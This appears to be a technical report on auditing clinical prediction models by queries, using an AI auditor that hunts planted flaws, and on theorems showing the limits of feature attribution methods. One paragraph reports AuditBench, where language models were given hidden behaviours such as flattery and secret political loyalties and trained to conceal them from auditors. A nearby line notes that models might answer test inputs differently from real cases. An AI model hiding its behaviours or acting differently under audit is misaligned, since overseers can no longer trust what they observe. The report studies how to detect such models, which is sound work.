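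A surrogate can have a high $R^2$ without containing the flaw. The analyst's formula has no terms for sharp steps or for most of the planted subgroups, yet its $R^2$ was at least 0.968 on every logistic regression, including the flawed ones. GPT-6 Astra's format is also limited. It can multiply age by another input but cannot restrict an effect to people over 80, so it can only approximate a flaw in such a subgroup. The separate list of problems fills this gap because it can include a subgroup's exact conditions.

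### Finding the planted flaws

GPT-6 Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs, or 96 per cent. The three runs on each model always agreed, so the effective sample size is 24 models, and the 95 per cent interval is 80 to 99 per cent. For steps, a report counted as correct if its cut-off was off by no more than a tenth of the input's usual range, so some correct reports may not give the exact location.

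All three failures were on one logistic regression, in which Liu and Yang had reversed the effect of a visuospatial disorder. This was the smallest reversal, from 0.29 to −0.29. The other effects ranged in size from 0.44 to 1.75 before they were reversed. GPT-6 Astra found the reversed effect of unconsciousness in all three runs. A flaw that affects few patients can be easy to find if an auditor only has to switch one input on and off.

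Liu and Yang wrote a script that found all 24 flaws using only queries. They knew the three kinds of flaw when they wrote it, and they gave it a list of established risk factors with the expected direction of each one's effect. GPT-6 Astra had to rely on its own medical knowledge and design its own search, but its prompt also described the kinds of flaw. The script is the better choice for a hospital that already knows which flaws to look for.

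### Problems that were small or absent

The auditor also reported many other problems. A program checked these against the audited model, usually by testing whether the reported step or subgroup shifted the log-odds by at least 0.25. Of 1,089 checkable reports, 655 (60 per cent) failed. Liu and Yang had expected at most 10 per cent to fail. They sorted the failures into three groups after seeing the results.

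| Type of report | Checkable | Passed | Present but too small | True only for some patients | Not found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step | 921 | 378 | 409 | 50 | 84 |
| Wrong direction | 113 | 22 | 0 | 29 | 62 |
| Subgroup | 55 | 34 | 3 | 0 | 18 |

Most failures were real steps in the boosted trees and explainable boosting machines, which are built from steps. Their median size was 0.15, enough to raise a risk from 21.5 to 24.1 per cent. Liu and Yang set no minimum size for this group, and one in eight steps was smaller than 0.05, so many of these reports were correct but unimportant.

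Reports of wrong directions were much less reliable. GPT-6 Astra found the planted reversals in 21 runs, so they account for at least 21 of the 22 reports that passed. At most one of the other 92 reports passed.

The order of the list helped when there was a large flaw, with the planted flaw coming first in 68 of the 69 successful runs. But GPT-6 Astra also listed problems in 21 of 24 runs on clean models, and the top one passed the check in only six of them. The top item therefore can't be trusted without a check, which requires more queries but no patient outcomes.

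Nusrat and Nusrat (2026), in *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks*, also found it hard to confirm that a healthy network had no flaws. They asked Claude Opus 5.5 to read, without tools, the weights of small networks that screen radiotherapy requests. It identified the broken rule in 16 of 18 flawed networks. When it was not forced to answer, it cleared only two of five healthy ones.

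### From the model to patients

The eight clean models yielded 601 unexpected relationships, those outside the list of established risk factors. To test whether the models had learned something new about disease, Liu and Yang added each relationship to a regression on the later patients and checked whether it was statistically significant and in the predicted direction. Only 11 per cent passed both checks, compared with 6 per cent of random pairs of inputs.

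A regression scan of the training data, which used no language model, produced a shorter list of relationships, and 28 per cent of them held. When Liu and Yang kept only the relationships that also passed a test on the training data, 33 per cent of GPT-6 Astra's held, compared with 30 per cent of the scan's. With repeated relationships counted once, 19 of GPT-6 Astra's survived, and the scan had also found 16 of those. Describing the model added little to analysing the data directly, because an accurate description of a flexible model includes the noise it learned.

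### Queries compared with weights

Liu and Yang repeated the audits of the two clean neural networks with the weights loaded into the tool. The average $R^2$ was 0.951 with the weights and 0.947 without them. This comparison covers only the surrogates, because Liu and Yang did not give GPT-6 Astra the weights of any flawed model.

Their earlier study, *Computation, not weight access* (Liu and Yang, 2026), fills part of that gap. They trained networks of up to 38,401 weights on simulated patient data with planted relationships. With a calculation tool, GPT-6 Astra recovered the planted relationship in all 39 runs, and its surrogates were as accurate with queries alone as with the weights. One network under-predicted deaths among women farmers over 65 because its training labels had missed some of those deaths. GPT-6 Astra identified this group in all three runs with the weights and all three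 without them.

Weights were much less useful without the tool. When GPT-6 Astra had to read 3,457 weights as text, it recovered a planted interaction in only one of three runs. *Weight Oracles* (2026) also concludes that computation rather than access limited a language model trained to read weights.

With 25 inputs and exact outputs, 26 predictions are enough to estimate a neural network's gradient for one patient by finite differences. The auditor could therefore estimate the gradient even though the tool did not provide it. Repairing a network, however, requires changing its weights.

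### Larger inputs, limited queries and unknown flaws

A model with 25 inputs has only 300 pairs of inputs, so an auditor can test them all. The 150,528 values of a small colour photograph form about 11.3 billion pairs. Newer clinical models can also have much longer inputs. Comet, the model in *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale* (2025), reads a patient's medical history as a sequence of events and estimates a risk from 80 generated futures. At a true risk of 20 per cent, 80 samples give a standard error of about 0.28 in log-odds, so an auditor could not reliably detect a shift of 0.25 from a single estimate.

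Outside auditors may also have to ration their queries, because many prediction services limit the rate of calls or charge for each one (*CAFÉ*, 2025). *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris, 2026) considers auditors who see only yes-or-no decisions. Seeing only those decisions would hide most of the small shifts that GPT-6 Astra measured. An accurate surrogate is also a copy of the model, so *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026) proposes audits that estimate one property, such as the gap in outcomes between groups, without reconstructing the model.

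Narrow flaws are harder to find than the ones in the stroke models. Nusrat and Nusrat trained three networks to mishandle requests with a missing structure if the target volume was between 212 and 216 cubic centimetres. With at most 150 queries and no calculation tool, Claude Opus 5.5 found this flaw in one of the three. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *Auditing Near-Optimal Policies Can Be Exponentially Hard*, prove a general limit for reinforcement learning, and the same counting argument applies here. If an exception is equally likely to be in any of $M$ places and each query can test at most $b$ of them, $n$ queries identify it with probability at most

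$$\frac{nb + 1}{M}$$

The stroke models have 21 yes-or-no inputs, so there are about 2.1 million possible combinations. If a flaw affected just one combination, 100,000 queries would have less than a 5 per cent chance of finding it.

Systems with memory add another difficulty, because the auditor has to choose sequences of inputs. In *ChiProgramBench* (Gou, Yang and colleagues, 2026), GPT-6 Astra tried to rebuild digital circuits by querying them, and its circuits passed every hidden test in 20 of 54 trials. One circuit failed 2 of 169 tests because the model had never sent the type of request they used.

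Success also falls when the auditor doesn't know what kind of flaw to expect. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted behaviours such as flattery and secret political loyalties in 56 language models and trained the models not to admit them. An agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 could make up to ten guesses per run, and these included the right behaviour in 35.5 per cent of runs with ordinary chat and 58.0 per cent with the best query-based tool. Tools that used the models' internals did worse than the best query-based tool. The agent was weaker than GPT-6 Astra and the targets were more complex, so the missing hint explains only part of the gap from 96 per cent.

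Any audit through queries also assumes that the model answers test inputs the same way it answers real cases.

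## Two models with the same attributions and opposite behaviour

If every model had a useful gradient and every provider returned it, anyone could compute Integrated Gradients (IG) for any prediction. They still might not know whether raising a feature would raise or lower the output.

Two models with a single input $x$ show why. For both, the baseline is 0 and the input is 1.

$$f(x) = x, \qquad g(x) = \begin{cases} 3x & \text{for } x \le 0.5 \\ 2 - x & \text{for } x > 0.5 \end{cases}$$

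Both outputs are 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input. A complete method's attributions must sum to this rise of 1, and there is only one feature, so IG and the Shapley value both give it 1. But if $x$ increases to 1.1, $f$ rises to 1.1 and $g$ falls to 0.9. The plain gradient distinguishes the two models because it is 1 for $f$ and −1 for $g$.

Models can also behave identically near the input and get opposite attributions. Let $k(x)$ equal $x$ above 0.5 and $2 - 3x$ below it. Near the input, $k$ equals $f$, but its output at the baseline is 2, so its attribution is −1.

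### When attributions are no better than guessing

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that models with many inputs have the same problem. The theorem covers every attribution method that is complete and linear. Here, a method is complete if its attributions add up to the model's output minus its average output over the baseline, which may be a single input or a distribution of inputs. A method is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of one-feature functions $f_j(x_j)$, each feature gets the attribution it would get if its own function were the whole model. Interventional Shapley values have both properties, and so does IG for sufficiently smooth models, but the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME do not.

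The theorem treats the user's problem as a hypothesis test. The user wants to know how the output responds when feature $j$ moves by up to $\delta$ from its current value, and has two candidate answers, such as "it rises" and "it falls". They see only the attributions and apply some rule to them, which may involve chance. Specificity is the rule's lowest probability of answering "rises" over all possible models that rise. Sensitivity is its lowest probability of answering "falls" over all possible models that fall. A coin flip scores ½ on each. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for every rule

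$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \le 1$$

so no rule beats guessing in the worst case. They make two assumptions:

- The feature can take values outside the range being asked about, and the baseline includes some of those values. If the baseline is the training data, one such example is enough.
- The class of possible models is rich. For each candidate answer, it must contain all the models that behave that way near the input and consist of straight pieces elsewhere. Large enough ReLU networks meet this condition because they can represent any function made of connected straight pieces.

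The proof constructs a model with any chosen behaviour near the input and any chosen attribution. The model uses only feature $j$, so by linearity and completeness the attribution equals the output minus the average output over the baseline. Changing the model's slope far from the input changes that average without changing the behaviour nearby. For example, suppose the input is $x = 1$, the baseline is 0, and the model falls linearly from 1.1 to 0.9 as $x$ goes from 0.9 to 1.1, so its output at the input is 1. If a straight line connects this segment to an output of 1 at the baseline, the attribution is 0. If the line starts from −4 instead, the attribution is 5.

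A rising model and a falling model can therefore both get attributions of 0 for every feature. If the user's rule returns "falls" with probability $p$ when all attributions are 0, its specificity is at most $1 - p$ and its sensitivity is at most $p$.

Bilodeau and colleagues also show that when models are drawn at random, the attribution and the slope can often have opposite signs. In a version of their example, the model is $ax^2 - x$ with $a$ drawn from a standard normal distribution, the input is 1, and the baseline has mean 0 and mean square ½. The attribution is $a/2 - 1$ and the slope is $2a - 1$, so their signs differ when $a$ is between ½ and 2, which happens 29 per cent of the time.

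### The gradient's own limit

In another proposition, they prove that the plain gradient always detects whether the output is sensitive to small enough changes, but how small depends on the model. If the user chooses the range before the model is fixed, the gradient can fail too, because a model's output may be flat at the input and change sharply halfway to the edge of the range.

*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) proves a general result of this kind. It compares the models that fit a known prediction with the models that fit both the prediction and its explanation. The explanation is informative if, with positive probability, the second group can label a random sample of inputs in fewer ways. Gradients fail to meet this weak condition when the model could be any differentiable function, even with explanations for several inputs.

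### Experiments on eight datasets

The theorem allows for the possibility that trained networks are better behaved than the models in the proof. To check, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of five tables and three image datasets. The tables included credit approvals and chess positions, and the images were MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. For 20 test examples per dataset, they moved one feature at a time by up to 10 per cent of its range and recorded the output. They then tested whether attributions could answer two questions:

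- Does raising the feature increase the output more than lowering it? The test answered yes if the attribution exceeded a threshold.
- Does the output vary more than it does for 80 per cent of comparable changes? The test answered yes if the size of the attribution exceeded a threshold.

SHAP and IG performed close to chance in almost every case. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some tabular datasets, but on images every method was close to chance.

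The first test understates what SHAP and IG attributions reveal because it ignores whether a feature is above or below its baseline. Suppose a score is twice the applicant's standardised income, which is −0.5, or half a standard deviation below average. With the average as the baseline, the attribution is −1, although raising income would raise the score. Dividing the attribution by the difference from the baseline gives the correct slope, 2. For a linear model whose inputs are spread evenly around the average, the test would fail even though this division recovers the slope. This may partly explain why IG generally did better with each feature's minimum as the baseline, since no input is below the minimum.

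The experiment shows that a common way of reading attributions is unreliable. The theorem is broader because it also covers rules that divide by the difference. The image results matter less in practice, because few people need to know what happens when one pixel changes by 10 per cent.

### Which earlier cases the theorem covers

| Model | Does it meet the assumptions? |
|---|---|
| Large image classifier | Yes, for pixels that differ enough from the baseline |
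| Lending score with trees and a neural network | Yes, if the network is large enough |
| TabPFN | Unclear, because its fixed weights may limit the shapes its predictions can take |
| Boosted trees | No, because their outputs change in steps |
| Graph network, with bonds as features | No, because a bond is either present or absent |
| Language model, with words kept or deleted | No, for the same reason |
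| Logistic regression for stroke risk | No, because its log-odds are linear |

For the mixed lending score, the theorem also applies to Generalized Integrated Gradients, which is complete and linear. For the logistic regression, dividing the attribution by the difference from the baseline gives the exact coefficient, so the problem does not arise.

Trees need a separate argument, but the outcome is similar. Suppose two tree models use only income. Both give 0 points up to an income of 50 and 0.6 points from there to 65. Above 65, one gives 0.9 and the other 0.2. For an applicant with income 60 and a baseline of 40, income's Shapley value is 0.6 in both models, yet raising income to 70 would increase the score in one and lower it in the other. The gradient at 60 is 0 in both, so it doesn't distinguish them either.

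Günther and colleagues prove that SHAP is uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth but informative for shallow ones. If the user knows that the income model has only one threshold, they can infer from an attribution of 0.6 that the threshold lies between 40 and 60, so every income above 60 must get the same score.

A feature with only two values has no nearby values at which to test the model. If it is the model's only feature, a complete attribution equals the effect of removing it, and there is nothing more to learn about how the model uses it. With two such features, models that behave differently can receive the same attributions. For example, the two-bond rules for molecules, which had identical IG attributions, also have identical Shapley values.

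A Shapley value of 0 can also be misleading. Suppose the output is 1 when exactly one of two features is present and 0 otherwise. When both are present, each has a Shapley value of 0, because adding it first raises the output by 1 and adding it second lowers it by 1. Yet removing either one would raise the output from 0 to 1. Bilodeau and colleagues quote a study of cancer trials that took Shapley values near 0 to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on survival, an inference that would be wrong for the two features above.

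### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend that users first state exactly what they want to know, then evaluate the model at enough inputs to find out. One extra query at 1.1 distinguishes $f$ from $g$. The applicant who expects a raise to 70 can submit that income and read the new score.

The number of queries needed rises quickly when the question involves several features at once. Bilodeau and colleagues consider ten features that can each change by up to 5 per cent, in a model whose output never changes faster than any single input. They calculate that about 20,000 random queries would have a more than 90 per cent chance of detecting a change in output of at least 1 per cent.

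This is too optimistic if the largest change is in a corner of the range, because random queries must then land in a region about 1,000 times smaller. A regular grid avoids the problem because, with three well-placed values per feature, some grid point is always close enough to the peak to reveal it. The grid takes 3 queries for one feature and $3^{10}$, or 59,049, for all ten.

These figures depend on a known limit on how fast the output can change. Without one, queries can miss a narrow spike between any two tested points. Repeated evaluation also covers only the behaviour being tested, so testing how the model handles income will not reveal a fault in how it handles age.

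### Equally good models that rank features differently

Attributions can also differ between models that make the same predictions. Of the two lending models described earlier, one used only income and the other used only the debt ratio. They agreed on every applicant in the data but had different top features, and each ranking is correct for its own model.

Caraker and colleagues turn this into a theorem, which they call the Attribution Impossibility. It concerns rankings of features by overall importance, such as the average size of their SHAP values, and three properties a ranking might have:

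- It is faithful to a model if it places feature $j$ above feature $k$ whenever $j$ has the higher importance in that model.
- It is stable if it is the same for every model that the training procedure could produce.
- It is complete if it puts one feature of every pair above the other, with no ties. This is unrelated to attributions adding up to the prediction.

The theorem assumes the Rashomon property: for any two features in a correlated group, some model ranks one higher and another model reverses the order. A complete ranking must pick an order for the pair, and if it is also stable, it must use that order for both models, which makes it unfaithful to one of them. No ranking can therefore be faithful, stable and complete.

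Caraker and colleagues proved the theorem in Lean, a program that checks proofs. The theorem assumes the Rashomon property, so whether a particular pair of features has it still depends on the data and the training procedure. The theorem also differs from the result of Bilodeau and colleagues. Caraker and colleagues describe that result as proving that completeness and linearity cannot coexist, which is wrong because Shapley values have both.

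### How often rankings change

In practice, two features must be both correlated and similarly important for retraining to reverse their order often. Caraker and colleagues trained 50 boosted-tree models on a breast cancer dataset with different random seeds. "Worst perimeter" and "worst area" have a correlation of 0.98, and their order reversed 48 per cent of the time. "Mean area" and "mean concave points" have a correlation of 0.82 but differ more in importance, and their order reversed only 2 per cent of the time. On 32,581 loans from LendingClub, none of the three correlated pairs was unstable. The paper's summary that ranking correlated features is a coin flip is therefore too strong.

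Part of the instability in the cancer data came from using different training and test data for each seed. When both were held fixed, the number of unstable pairs fell from 162 to 102 out of 435.

Caraker and colleagues also trained 20 models on each of 77 public datasets and found instability in 68 per cent of the datasets. They counted a dataset as unstable if at least one pair of correlated features reversed in more than a tenth of the models, so datasets with many features had more chances to be counted. The rate was 35 per cent for datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93 per cent for those with 20 or more. They call 68 per cent a conservative lower bound because 20 models can miss an unstable pair. But a pair with a true reversal rate of 5 per cent would exceed the threshold by chance 7.5 per cent of the time, and a large dataset may have hundreds of pairs.

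Neural networks can be less stable than trees. On the cancer data, 87 per cent of pairs were unstable across networks, and repeated KernelSHAP runs on a single network suggested that sampling error explained little of this. *Signal or noise?* found a similar problem in networks that classify heart recordings. Attribution maps for networks trained with different seeds had an average correlation of only 0.52, although all the networks performed well.

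This could change the reasons lenders give rejected applicants. In a simulation by Caraker and colleagues with five correlated income features, the main reason for rejection depended on which of 25 models the lender used for 43 per cent of 6,602 rejected applicants.

### Averaging over models

To get a stable ranking, Caraker and colleagues propose training many models with different seeds, averaging each feature's importance and reporting ties where the data do not support an order. They call the method DASH. Let $\Delta$ be the true average difference in importance between two features, and let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of that difference across models. To get the order right 95 per cent of the time, the number of models must be at least

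$$M = 2.71\, \frac{\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

If the difference is half the standard deviation, 11 models are enough. For perimeter and area in the cancer data, the difference is about 0.15 standard deviations, and the formula gives 120 models.

The reported order of perimeter and area reversed 30 per cent of the time with averages of 25 models, but never with averages of 50. There were only 50 models in total, so every average of 50 was probably the same average. By the formula, about 14 per cent of independent averages of 50 would still give the wrong order.

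If two features are exactly equal in importance, adding more models will not settle their order, because random variation will still put one slightly ahead. Declaring a tie makes the result stable, and Caraker and colleagues do this using a significance test on the difference.

DASH multiplies the training compute by $M$ and requires the training data, so a customer who only has API access cannot use it. Its explanation also describes an average over many models instead of the deployed one. If a lender's deployed model relies mainly on income, income and debt might still tie in an average over 25 models. That average is useful to a researcher who wants to know which features tend to matter, but it is a doubtful basis for explaining a rejection, because the lender has to give the reasons for its own decision and only one of those models scored the applicant.

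### Defences of attribution

Both theorems concern what can happen, which may differ from what usually happens. Training might rarely produce a model whose output rises steeply and then turns just before the input. The LendingClub rankings were stable, the gradient did well on some of Bilodeau and colleagues' tables, and IG usually found the right atoms in the hand-set chemical networks. But finding the atoms that matter is weak evidence that IG can show how the output would respond to a small change.

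Restricting the class of models is a stronger defence because it can provide a guarantee. Günther and colleagues prove that gradients are informative when a model's gradients and curvature are both low. Suppose the slope at the input is 1 and can change by at most 4 per unit of $x$. Any increase in $x$ of less than 0.5 then raises the output. Bilodeau and colleagues note that limiting steepness alone does not make complete and linear methods reliable. A lender can limit the depth of its trees, but users of large networks rarely know a useful limit on curvature.

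Another response is to give up completeness. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) calls it overly restrictive and builds attributions from simple indicator functions, keeping only linearity. Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem does not apply to methods without completeness, but dropping it does not guarantee better answers. The gradient isn't complete either, and it has its own failures.

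Some criticisms also treat attributions as descriptions of the data, when they are meant to describe the model. *Explainable AI needs formalization* objects that gradients, IG, SHAP and LIME credit suppressor variables, which have no statistical association with the target. Suppose one column records income plus a random error and another records only the error. A good model of repayment subtracts the second column from the first to recover income, so it uses a column that cannot predict repayment by itself. Crediting that column is correct as an explanation of the model, but would be a mistake if the aim were to find what predicts repayment.

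Attributions may still be good enough for a rough screen. Günther and colleagues expect their negative results to matter less for exploring data and debugging than for legal or safety-critical decisions. A developer can use attributions to pick ten suspicious features out of thousands, then test them by querying the model. These tests will show which of the ten don't matter, but they won't recover a feature that the screen missed because its attribution was 0. The developer should therefore also test features with large gradients and a random sample of the rest.
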